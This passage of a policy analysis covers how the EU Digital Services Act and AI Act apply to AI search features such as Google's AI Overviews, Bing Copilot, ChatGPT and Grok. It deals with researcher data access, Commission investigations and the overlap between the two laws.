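It is unclear how far AI answers count as "publicly accessible", a term the DSA does not define. In Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025), the legal scholar Daphne Keller argues for a broad reading that covers whatever a platform displays to the public, with limits on each research project to protect privacy. Keller writes about posts, but applied to AI Overviews, this reading would cover any overview that a member of the public can get by typing a query, though not one shown earlier to someone else, which only Google may have kept.

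The Commission's position on scraping could make large tests easier. In the 2023 study of Bing Chat, defences against automated access kept the researchers from running most of their prompts. Researchers facing the same defences could now ask Microsoft to let their software through. Microsoft might reply that scraping copies posts that already exist, whereas sending a chatbot thousands of questions makes it produce new text, which costs money. That argument has some merit against unlimited testing but is weaker against a few thousand queries, because a search engine also builds its ordinary results pages on request.

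Automated tests use invented queries from artificial users. They can measure how often an assistant gets a particular question wrong, but not how often real people ask it or what they do after reading the answer. Researchers can also use data donation, in which volunteers share what they see, for example through a browser extension. This captures real searches, but volunteers may differ from other users, and a study would need a great many of them to cover searches in Maltese or about a rare medical question.

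Vetted access could give researchers people's real queries and the answers they received, if the provider has kept them. A provider that does not store its AI answers can tell the coordinator that it has no access to the data. It must substantiate this, and the coordinator considers whether the gap is permanent or temporary. The delegated regulation does not expressly require providers to start recording answers, so one that deletes them quickly might avoid a request that a provider that keeps them would have to meet.

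### What researchers could ask for

The table sets out the most useful data on AI answers, with the objections a provider would probably raise.

| Data | What researchers could learn | Privacy objection | Trade secret or security objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of real queries and answers | Error rates on what people actually ask | Strong, since queries can reveal illnesses, beliefs and names | Competitors could learn from the answers |
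| Records of when a summary appears | Whether filters treat languages and parties evenly | Weak for counts by topic | People could learn how to get round the filters |
| Citation counts for each website | Whether a few sites dominate | Very weak | Site owners could use them to manipulate source selection |
| Click logs | Which news outlets lose visits | Strong for individuals, weak for totals | Shows how well Google's product performs |
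| Results of A/B tests and accuracy tests | What a summary or safeguard changes | Weak if the results are totals | Could reveal unreleased features and test methods |

Trade secret objections rarely justify refusing the data altogether. Under a recital in the delegated regulation, commercial considerations can justify changing how researchers get access, but they do not automatically justify refusing it. Google could reasonably keep the exact rule for triggering an overview inside a secure environment. It would struggle to justify the same restriction on a yearly count of the websites it cites, because anyone can estimate that count by running enough searches.

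Privacy is the stronger objection for queries. Someone who searches for a rare disease together with the name of a village may be identifiable without any account details. The usual remedy is to remove queries that few people have typed, but that can distort the results. Suppose 600 of 1,000 searches are for 20 common queries, and the other 400 are all different. Removing the rare ones deletes 95% of the distinct queries and 40% of the searches. If the AI answers are wrong 5% of the time on common queries and 15% on rare ones, the true error rate is 9%, but the cleaned sample shows 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

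Google has already fought the Commission over data sharing under another law, the Digital Markets Act, which imposes competition duties on the largest technology companies. Google must now give rival search engines and AI chatbots daily search records, and it failed to have more than 90% of unique queries removed from them, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). The data covers rankings, queries, clicks and views (Southern, 2026, *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe*). Google has appealed, objecting that it would have to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

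If competitors can receive such records, it is hard to argue that vetted researchers working in a secure system can't receive them. But the appeal could still change the terms, and a court might accept Google's view of the privacy risk.

Providers may prefer to give researchers aggregate figures. Companies tend to interpret "data" in Article 40 as aggregated, anonymous, ready-made datasets, according to a summary of Annabell (2026), *Regulating a floating signifier*. Aggregate figures are adequate for studying clicks and citations but much less useful for studying accuracy, because a researcher who receives only an error rate has to trust the company's definition of an error.

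A narrower request could avoid much of the conflict. Researchers could give Google a list of 500 common election questions and ask for every overview it showed in response during one month, without any information about the users. They would see how the answers varied between real people, and nobody's unusual searches would leave the company. This would miss errors on rare questions, which researchers could probably study only in a secure environment. Other scientists couldn't then check the results against the data, because they wouldn't be allowed to see it. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that such research may need new forms of peer review.

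Competition regulators may not supply the missing data on AI answers. According to North Star Inbound's *Content Caffeine #68*, the UK requires Google to give publishers figures on impressions and clicks, but did not grant publishers' request for separate data on AI Overviews or for the types of query that trigger AI features.

### What opens for ChatGPT in January 2027

Both routes to data will apply to ChatGPT once OpenAI's top-tier duties begin. OpenAI will need a contact point for researchers and a public catalogue of its data. Researchers without an affiliation will be able to collect anything publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, and on the Commission's reading in the X case, OpenAI can't forbid this in its terms. Vetted researchers could request data on which news sites ChatGPT cites, how often users follow the links, or how error rates changed when OpenAI replaced a model.

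Conversations are more sensitive than search queries because people paste in letters and medical results and describe their relationships. OpenAI could run the researchers' analysis on its own systems and return only the counts. The delegated regulation leaves room for this because it allows forms of access other than a copy of the data or a secure environment.

OpenAI might object that conversations without a web search fall outside its designation. It would have to persuade Coimisiún na Meán during vetting or go to court, because a provider can't ask for changes to a reasoned request on the ground that the data is out of scope. If researchers requested data on teenagers' late-night conversations, the regulator or a court might therefore have to decide whether ordinary chat is a "related system" before the Commission rules on it.

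An application filed in the first week of January 2027 should get a decision by about the end of April. Even if OpenAI objected at every opportunity, the process would end around September, roughly six months before the company must publish its first risk assessment. That timetable may not hold, since no application succeeded in the procedure's first ten months.

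## Information requests and investigations by the Commission

The Commission can ask a company how well its AI search feature works without waiting for an audit or a researcher's application. It has done so with Google and Microsoft, and it has gone further with Grok, X's chatbot, by opening formal proceedings.

### From a question to a fine

Article 65 lets the Commission investigate a designated service before opening formal proceedings. The Commission can start on its own initiative or after a national coordinator refers a suspected breach. It usually follows the steps below, though it can skip some.

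| Step | Article | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 67(2) | The Commission asks for information by a set date | Eight services, on generative AI, March 2024 |
| Binding request | 67(3) | The Commission orders the company to answer | Bing, May 2024 |
| Formal proceedings | 66 | The Commission opens an investigation into a suspected breach | X, over Grok, January 2026 |
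| Preliminary findings | 73 | The Commission explains what it thinks the company did wrong, and the company can reply | Meta, over scam advertisements, December 2026 |
| Commitments | 71 | The Commission makes the company's promises binding and closes the case | TikTok, over its advertising archive, December 2025 |
| Non-compliance decision | 73 and 74 | The Commission finds a breach and can impose a fine | X, €120 million, December 2025 |

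A simple request and a binding one can contain the same questions, but a company faces penalties for not replying only if the request is binding, as the European Commission (2024) reminded X in May 2024. A company can challenge a binding request in the EU courts.

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it suspects a breach, before it has found one. National coordinators must then send the Commission what they know about the matter. If users face an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures before the investigation ends.

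A company can still avoid a fine after preliminary findings by offering changes that the Commission accepts. The Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, includes two contrasting cases. On 5 December 2025 the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments to improve its advertising archive, which the Commission had preliminarily found deficient. The same day it fined X, partly over faults in X's advertising archive.

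Companies usually have days or weeks to answer a request. The DSA sets no deadline for the Commission to decide what to do with a referral or to finish an investigation.

### The 2024 requests on generative AI

On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent simple requests about generative AI to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. LinkedIn also received a request that day, but it concerned targeted advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA*.

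The Commission asked how the eight services were reducing the risks from hallucinations, viral deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. It also asked for internal documents on their risk assessments, The Decoder reported. The companies had until 5 April to answer the questions about elections and until 26 April to answer the rest, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* (2024).

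Sending similar questions to all eight made sense because the Commission was drafting its election guidelines and could compare the answers. But the products had different problems, since a video app mainly has to deal with what its users upload, while a search assistant can itself make up a false polling date. Of the two search engines, only Bing already offered AI-written answers in the EU.

Microsoft's first reply did not satisfy the Commission, so on 17 May 2024 the Commission sent a binding request for internal documents and data that the company had not disclosed. The request covered Copilot in Bing, which wrote answers, and Image Creator by Designer, which made pictures from users' descriptions. The Commission suspected that Bing may have breached the DSA over the three risks it had asked about in March (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under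 the Digital Services Act*, 2024).

Microsoft had until 27 May to reply, ten days before voting began in the European Parliament elections. If it missed the deadline, it risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual income or turnover, plus daily penalties. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the fine could reach €2 billion and the penalties about €27 million a day.

*Microsoft urged to answer EU questions on Generative AI* (Kroet, 2024) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the company had been "fully cooperating" with the earlier, voluntary request. This is compatible with the Commission's account, because a company can answer every question in a voluntary request and still withhold the internal documents that would show whether its answers are right.

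By early November 2026, almost 32 months after its first questions, the Commission had not announced a breach by Bing, opened formal proceedings over it, or fined Microsoft under the DSA. It may have found the documents reassuring, obtained changes informally, or left the file open, and the DSA doesn't require it to announce which.

Microsoft split Copilot from Bing in October 2024, less than five months after the binding request, so the assistant the Commission had asked about was no longer part of the designated service. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft did this because of the request. The Commission could still pursue what happened before the split, since the DSA gives it five years to impose a fine and each request for information restarts that period. But a decision now would concern a product that no longer exists in that form.

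### The German complaint and referral

Publishers and civil society groups pressed for an investigation of Google's AI Overviews. In September 2025 a German alliance complained to the Bundesnetzagentur and asked for the Commission to open proceedings. Its members included the newspaper publishers' association BDZV, the German Journalists' Association, European newspaper and magazine associations, and AlgorithmWatch, according to *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews* (Brooker, 2025).

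The alliance argued that Google uses journalism to produce a competing product, which takes away the readers and advertising income that pay for the journalism. It also objected that outsiders can't see how the technology works and that it spreads false or invented content. heise online's *AI summaries* reports that Corint Media, a collecting society for media companies' copyrights, announced the complaint on the alliance's behalf. Most members therefore have money at stake, as does heise's publisher, which disclosed that it belongs to some of the associations. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the Commission would have to separate harm to publishers from harm to the public.

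A national coordinator can turn a complaint into a formal request to the Commission under Article 65, but coordinators rarely do. In 2025 the German coordinator received 2,033 complaints about possible DSA breaches through its portal, forwarded 237 to Ireland and made one Article 65 request to the Commission.

The Koordinierungsstelle für Digitale Dienste doesn't name the company in that request, but it was probably Google. AGCOM's president, Giacomo Lasorella, said in February 2026 that the German authority had already raised Google's AI search with Brussels, and AGCOM later confirmed in its own referral that Germany had sent a similar request.

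### How Italy built its case

More is known about the Italian referral because AGCOM published its decision. FIEG, the newspaper publishers' federation, complained on 16 October 2025 about lost readers and false answers. It also objected that publishers can't effectively keep their work out of AI Overviews. FIEG said they must let Google use their articles without payment or risk disappearing from ordinary search results too.

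AGCOM thought the complaint deserved a closer look and sent Google questions on 26 November. They covered five subjects:

- the terms of use for AI Overviews and AI Mode
- how Google collects data, profiles users and trains its systems
- how the features write answers and rank sources
- Google's relations with publishers and other rights holders
- how Google checks the answers

Google replied on 9 January 2026. It said AGCOM had no valid legal basis for asking such detailed questions about how the features are designed, work and are governed, but answered them anyway in what it called "a spirit of loyal cooperation and good faith".

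Google's objection looks reasonable based on the text of Article 65(3)(c), on which AGCOM had relied. The provision allows a referral to include information the coordinator gathered on its own initiative, but it doesn't require a company to help write the referral. The Commission can compel answers about systemic risks, and Google's home coordinator is in Ireland. If another company refused to reply, a coordinator in AGCOM's position might have to make its case from the complainant's evidence alone.

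On the substance, Google said that FIEG had not demonstrated a breach. It described the two features as a natural evolution of search and said that they put users' safety and the quality of information ahead of producing text. It said that both people and automated systems check the answers, and that users can switch off personalisation. It also pointed to a pilot programme of commercial partnerships with news publishers that it started in December 2025.

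AGCOM then held hearings with Google, FIEG and a federation of Catholic weeklies. It concluded that Google's clarifications had not entirely removed the concerns, especially about media pluralism. On 29 April 2026 it voted to refer AI Overviews and AI Mode to the Commission under Articles 27, 34 and 35. Biondi (2026) reports in *Google, Agcom takes AI search to the EU Commission* that Commissioner Elisa Giomi voted against the referral.

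A referral is easier to justify under Articles 34 and 35 than under Article 27. Under Articles 34 and 35, a national coordinator needs only a reason to suspect a breach. Article 27, on explaining recommender systems, is outside the section on very large platforms and search engines, so AGCOM, the Italian coordinator, must suspect a systematic breach with serious effects on users in Italy. It must also explain why a rule written for online platforms applies to a search engine. The Commission could drop Article 27 without losing much, because it can also examine unclear source selection as a risk to pluralism under Article 34.

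Even on Articles 34 and 35, the Italian file lacks Google's risk assessment, which AGCOM could hardly have obtained because Google sent its pre-launch assessment to the Commission. Click data from publishers can suggest that AI Overviews harm news sites, but deciding whether Google assessed that harm badly requires reading the assessment.

At the same meeting, AGCOM also set up a permanent forum where Google, other interested platforms and publishers can discuss copyright, pluralism and fair payment. The forum could help publishers sooner than a DSA case, which might force Google to reduce a risk but wouldn't set a price for their articles.

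### What the Commission has done about AI Overviews

The Commission was already examining Google's AI Overviews before either referral. According to heise online's *Fewer clicks on the web?*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euractiv that officials were looking at how the feature works in practice. The Commission was reviewing Google's pre-launch risk assessment in August 2025 and was still assessing the summaries that December, according to EPRS.

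Since the Italian referral, the Commission does not appear to have announced any further DSA step on AI Overviews or AI Mode. Its public activity on Google's AI features has instead relied on competition law and the Digital Markets Act. It has also asked publishers whether Google's opt-out from AI search is useful to them, with answers due by 28 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*).

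The Commission has not opened DSA proceedings after two national referrals, and its competition cases could be a good reason for that. If those cases led Google to give publishers real control over their content, part of the pluralism problem might shrink. But the cases would do little about false answers, which FIEG and the German alliance also complained about.

The complaints may have had some effect without a decision. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch found that AI Overviews on political topics were harder to get than in its earlier tests. It suggested that Google might be responding to the German complaint, but acknowledged that there could be another cause. The rules also seem to have slowed the rollout in the EU, since EPRS attributes its slower pace to regulatory reasons.

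### Grok and the duty to assess before launch

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people, and it produced sexualised images of adults and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

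On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two suspected failures. X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. It may also have deployed functions with a critical impact on those risks without first preparing an ad hoc risk assessment and sending it to the Commission.

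The charge about the missing assessment could be the easier one to prove. If X filed nothing, the Commission would have to show that X should have expected a critical impact, given what it could have known at launch, but not that any particular safeguard was inadequate. The risk of sexualised images was easy to foresee for a tool that lets anyone alter a stranger's photo. X could answer that it added image editing to a chatbot that was already on the platform, so no single update was critical. A search company could make a similar argument about a new model behind its AI summaries, so the decision matters beyond X.

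Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One of them classed the dissemination of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as adequate. Grok's omission is strong evidence that X's regular assessments left out an important feature, but weaker evidence that X filed nothing before launch. Google did make a pre-launch filing for AI Overviews, and its 2025 report didn't mention it either.

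Vergnolle also argues that X had to assess Grok, which is offered in three variants, because it is either part of X's service or a "related system". A Commission decision on this point could help settle whether ordinary chat in ChatGPT is a related system of its search feature. However, Grok's images spread publicly on X, while most ChatGPT conversations stay private. The Commission could decide against X because of that public distribution and leave the question about ChatGPT open.

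The Commission had asked X about generative AI long before the scandal. X's answers in spring 2024 covered its measures against the risks, and the Commission demanded more information by 17 May. Those answers could not have covered image tools that X had not yet released. Information requests are therefore of limited use for a product that changes every few months, which is why the duty to report before a launch is useful if companies obey it.

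The Grok investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Vergnolle described it that day as a critical test of the law. The Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings. Coimisiún na Meán is helping with the case, and the Commission has extended its older proceedings against X to cover the switch to a Grok-based recommender system, according to IT-Online.

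Vergnolle asks what hope there is of enforcing the DSA over disputed harms such as disinformation if the Commission can't enforce it over child abuse images, which almost no one disputes are illegal. Failure to enforce it over Grok would indeed be a bad sign for AI search, but success would be weaker evidence, because most wrong AI answers are lawful and the Commission would still have to show that the provider handled them badly.

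### What the findings against Meta contain

The best recent guide to such a case is the Commission's investigation of advertising on Meta's platforms. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive advertisements had received billions of views in the EU.

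The Commission objected to how Meta assessed the risk and how it responded to it. The right-hand column below shows how similar objections might apply to AI Overviews.

| Preliminary finding against Meta | Comparable question about AI Overviews |
|---|---|
| Meta did not properly assess how severe and how likely the scams were | How often are the answers wrong, and on which subjects? |
| It did not sufficiently examine known tactics, such as AI-made images of public figures promoting investments | Did Google examine known causes, such as claims that appear in none of the sources? |
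| The risk stayed largely the same over four annual assessments, and Meta failed to learn from experience | Did Google respond to errors and traffic losses that outsiders reported after launch? |
| Meta lacked adequate measures against fake accounts that post scams in bulk | Can Google stop people from planting false pages for the AI to repeat? |
| Users lacked adequate tools for reporting the advertisements | Can someone report a false overview, and does Google stop it from recurring? |

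The Commission identified what a careful company would have examined or done and found it missing, without saying how many scam advertisements would have been acceptable. This approach partly answers the objection that the DSA sets no threshold for a systemic risk. The Commission could probably find an assessment of AI answers similarly inadequate without first deciding whether 1% or 5% of answers may be wrong. For instance, if Google had never measured its error rate in smaller EU languages, that omission could support a finding regardless of what error rate was acceptable.

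It also proposes that Meta verify advertisers, make it easy to report large numbers of scams, exchange warnings with banks, train its reviewers, and use the best available evidence on how scammers work. For AI Overviews, the same standard of evidence would require Google to address experiments on lost clicks as well as its own tests.

A case against Google would be harder than one against Meta for two reasons. First, Meta's advertisements leave a record that investigators can count, whereas a generated answer may disappear after one user has seen it. The Commission would therefore depend more on Google's logs and internal tests, though it can demand both. Second, the Commission would struggle, for now, to show that Google had failed to learn, because only one published Google assessment covers AI Overviews in the EU, compared with the four annual assessments it could use for Meta.

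The Commission's evidence against Meta came from public research, Meta's answers to information requests, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. The German and Italian referrals could also be used as evidence in a case about AI Overviews.

Meta can now inspect the file and reply, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services before deciding whether to confirm its view and fine Meta. Failing to assess risks properly is a realistic basis for enforcement. In 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had inadequately analysed the risk of illegal products, and it later fined the company.

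A second set of preliminary findings, from November 2026, may be even more relevant to AI search. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns a "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system. The alleged harm comes from how an algorithm selects videos, even if each video may be legal. AI answers raise a similar problem when a summary draws on a few sources or sends readers away from small news sites.

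### Speed, secrecy and pressure from Washington

In a written answer to a 2025 European Parliament question (*Parliamentary question*), Virkkunen called the Commission's enforcement "swift and decisive", but the dates make "swift" hard to defend.

| Case | Starting point | Position | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, advertising, verification and researcher access | Proceedings, December 2023 | Fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
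| Meta, scam advertisements | Proceedings, April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | About 31 months |
| X, Grok | Proceedings, January 2026 | Undecided, December 2026 | Ten months |
| Bing, generative AI | First request, March 2024 | No proceedings by November 2026 | Almost 32 months |
| Google, AI Overviews | EU launch, March 2025 | No proceedings by November 2026 | About 19 months |

The delay can continue after a fine. In mid-July 2026, seven months after fining X, the Commission approved the company's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

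The European Commission's defence is that it has to respect procedure. It told the French Senate that it wanted to finish its cases as quickly as the law allows while respecting the companies' rights. This argument is serious because companies with large legal departments will challenge a fine in court, and judges could annul the decision if the Commission had withheld a document. Germany's coordinator also asks for patience, saying that enforcement is at an early stage and needs perseverance.

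But the right to inspect the file and reply to findings explains delay only late in a case, not why the Commission went almost 32 months without opening proceedings over Bing's AI features or announcing that it had no further concerns. Waiting for another year's risk assessment can strengthen a case, as the Meta findings show, but it suits cases about scam advertisements better than cases about AI search, because companies can change an AI search product within a year.

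Understaffing may be part of the explanation, at least for the national authorities that supply evidence. Planners of Germany's DSA law estimated that the country's coordinator needed about 70 specialist posts, but it had filled 30 at the end of 2025.

The delays are harder to judge because the Commission has not published Microsoft's answers or Google's pre-launch assessment of AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch complained that it remained "mysterious" whether and how Google had assessed the risks, although the Commission had already confirmed that an assessment existed. Some secrecy is justified, because the documents may reveal security weaknesses and a public investigation can damage a company that has done nothing wrong.

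AGCOM's decision suggests that the Commission could disclose more. Google gave AGCOM a non-confidential version of its answers within three weeks of its original reply. AGCOM then published a seven-page account of the complaint, its questions and Google's arguments, apparently without exposing how Google ranks pages. The Commission could publish similar summaries, and a short notice when it decides to take no further action. Such a notice would take little work, and other search companies could learn from it what the Commission considers good enough.

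The accusation about the United States is harder to test. Vergnolle writes that the US administration is putting intense pressure on European regulators to scale back DSA enforcement. The German coordinator reports that, after the US administration changed, some operators of very large platforms partly withdrew earlier promises to comply. It warns against letting the DSA become a bargaining chip between the EU and the US. The coordinator is a public authority that works with the Commission on these cases, so its account carries more weight than a campaigner's suspicion.

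The Commission told the French Senate that its DSA cases were continuing normally. Virkkunen (2026) also answered the charge of censorship, writing that the DSA protects people against the excessive removal of lawful content and that other laws define what is illegal. This is a good answer for deleted posts but a less complete one for AI search, because the risk duties also cover lawful but misleading answers, and a critic could object to the Commission judging how a company handles those.

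The pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies. It fined X in December 2025, opened the Grok case the following month and issued the Meta findings a year later. The size of the fines gives more cause for suspicion, but three fines for different breaches are too few to show a pattern. By early November 2026 the Commission had imposed €870 million in fines under the DSA, of which €750 million fell on AliExpress and Temu, which belong to Chinese groups, and €120 million on X. A large fine on Meta would reverse these proportions.

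Pressure might also discourage the Commission from opening a case at all. No public evidence shows that this has happened with AI Overviews. The Commission has not explained why it hasn't acted on the German and Italian referrals, so outsiders can't tell whether the reason is political caution, doubts about the evidence or a heavy workload.

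## How the Digital Services Act and the AI Act divide the oversight of AI search

The DSA regulates a generative search assistant as a service, and the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates the AI inside it. Both laws require companies to assess "systemic risks", but they use the term differently.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

Under the DSA, a systemic risk comes from a service's effect on society, while under the AI Act it comes from the abilities of a general-purpose AI model. Such a model, for example Google's Gemini, can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied a report on how the DSA fits with other laws, describes this as a contrast between a model's capabilities and a service's reach.

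The two acts partly overlap in how they treat systemic risk. Article 3(65) of the AI Act ties it to "high-impact capabilities", but also mentions a model's reach and its effects on public health, security and fundamental rights, all of which matter under the DSA too.

The two acts' triggers differ more clearly. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Performing that many would take about 29 days on 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. A model can pass that threshold before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas a search engine reaches the DSA's top tier only once enough people use it.

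| | DSA, designated services | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 45 million average monthly EU users, then designation | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the Commission |
| Who is responsible | The provider of the search engine or platform | The provider of the model |
| Risks covered | Illegal content, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and minors | Risks from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and wider harm to society |
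| Who tests | The provider, then an auditor it pays | The provider; the AI Office can run its own evaluations |
| What the provider must publish | Risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit report | A summary of the training data, but not the risk assessment |
| Who enforces | The Commission | The AI Office, which is part of the Commission |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

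The DSA makes much more information public than the AI Act does. The first EU-wide overview of systemic risks under the DSA drew on published risk assessments and audit reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released first report*. The summary of training data required by the AI Act would be of little use for a similar overview of AI models.

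The AI Act also has rules for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. Gemini is a model, and AI Overviews is part of a system that uses it.

### Recital 118

A company that builds its own model into its own search engine could have to assess the same risk twice. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent this. If a designated platform or search engine contains an AI model, the DSA's risk rules apply to that model. Authorities should then presume that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

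If Google's DSA assessment examines how often AI Overviews gives false voting information and what Google does about it, Google shouldn't have to repeat that work for the AI Act. But if testers found that the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, the assessment of Search would probably not cover that danger, and Google would have to address it under the AI Act.

The Commission's staff link the presumption to only one of the extra duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. On this reading, the provider must still report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks and evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. This interpretation is more sensible because a company that skipped the evaluation might never discover the risks that end the presumption.

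The European Commission concluded that recital 118 of the AI Act "does not provide a sufficiently operational solution". The AI Act applies earlier than the DSA, while a company is still developing a model and may not know which products will use it. The Act may also cover different risks. The recital doesn't specify how thorough a DSA assessment must be or who decides that a risk not covered by the DSA has emerged.

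A recital also can't cancel a duty that the articles impose. Another difficulty can arise when a search company licenses its model from another developer. The search company would write the DSA assessment, but the developer would owe the AI Act duties and might not have seen that assessment. It would be odd to presume that the developer had complied because its customer had assessed risks under the DSA.

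### One model under both laws

Google uses Gemini in Search and also sells access to it, so a new version of Gemini can illustrate how the two laws divide oversight. Suppose the new version exceeds the AI Act's compute threshold, as the largest current models almost certainly do.

During development, only the AI Act requires Google to look for systemic risks in the model. Google must evaluate what the model can do and secure it against theft. The DSA covers little at this stage because the model isn't yet part of a designated service.

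Google then offers the model to other companies through a programming interface, and a start-up uses it to build a travel assistant that attracts two million EU users. Google remains responsible for the model and the start-up for its own AI system, but neither has to write a DSA systemic risk assessment for the travel assistant. If a customer used the model to break into a hospital's computers, the relevant question would be whether Google had tested the model's hacking ability under the AI Act.

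When Google uses the same model in AI Overviews, Article 34 of the DSA applies as well. Google has to consider which pages the overviews cite, how often they give a wrong polling date and whether readers still visit news sites. Google can't assess these by testing the model alone, because they also depend on its search index and page layout.

Google's Gemini chatbot has no top-tier DSA duties, but the AI Act applies to it and to the model behind it.

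In this example, the presumption in recital 118 saves Google little work, because Google supplies the model outside Search and so needs a full AI Act assessment anyway. The recital would most help a company that used a model only inside its own designated service, which neither Google nor OpenAI does.

### What the Commission's report says on overlaps

In November 2025 the European Commission reported on how the DSA interacts with 54 other EU laws. Its staff found that 46 fully complement the DSA and that eight contain at least one provision that may overlap with it. *Bericht über die Anwendung von Artikel 33 der Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the German version of the report, acknowledges that parallel rules can cause legal uncertainty or disproportionate compliance work, and states that the Commission does not intend to withdraw or reopen the DSA.

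The DSA and the AI Act both restrict manipulation. Article 25 of the DSA bans deceptive interface design, and Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission treats the two bans as complementary. The AI Act's ban may matter more for AI search, because Article 25 is written for online platforms. But significant harm is a demanding condition, and an assistant that merely nudges people towards a paid subscription probably wouldn't meet it.

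The two laws' transparency rules are easier to combine. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. A search engine can use those marks to find and label fake images in its results, a measure suggested in Article 35 of the DSA.

Enforcement was a bigger problem because two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same feature. The Commission could be examining a search engine's risk assessment while a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products follow EU rules, examined the AI system inside it. EU legislators changed this arrangement the following summer.

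### The AI Office's new powers

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the AI Office the only authority that can enforce the AI Act against providers of two kinds of AI system:

- systems that are, or are built into, a designated platform or search engine
- most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model

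These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. AI Overviews and Bing's AI answers come under the AI Office because they are part of designated search engines. ChatGPT would come under it even without its designation, because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. Google's Gemini chatbot comes under it for the same reason.

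The AI Office's tools closely resemble those the Commission has under the DSA, including inspections, binding commitments and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The AI Act's maximum fine for banned practices is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, compared with the DSA's maximum of 6%.

These powers are strong, but the AI Office has few rules to enforce against a search assistant. The AI Act's accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets essential services. An ordinary search assistant is unlikely to qualify, and the amendments postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. That leaves mainly the banned practices and the transparency duties, and an AI Overview could comply with both while giving the wrong polling date.

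The amendments also make the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit the "first point of entry" for AI in designated services. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. This makes the quality of the DSA assessment more important, because if Google's report gives no error rate for AI Overviews, the AI Office, like everyone else, starts without that figure.

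Under recital 32 of the amendments, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. For example, if the Commission's DSA staff obtained Google's internal accuracy tests, the AI Office couldn't rely on them in an AI Act case without Google's consent and would have to request them itself. The restriction protects companies, which should know what they are suspected of when they hand over documents, but it weakens the advantage of having both enforcers in the same institution. The authorities must also take earlier fines for the same conduct into account, so that a company isn't punished twice.

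If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the European Parliament and Council require the AI Office to reply within four months and to give reasons if it declines. The DSA gives national authorities no such deadline. Under this rule, AGCOM would have had an answer about AI Overviews by the end of August 2026, but its complaint was mostly about media pluralism, which the AI Act does little to address.

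On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules on access to evidence and time limits for fines. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the AI Office normally has five years to fine a company, and that under the draft six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

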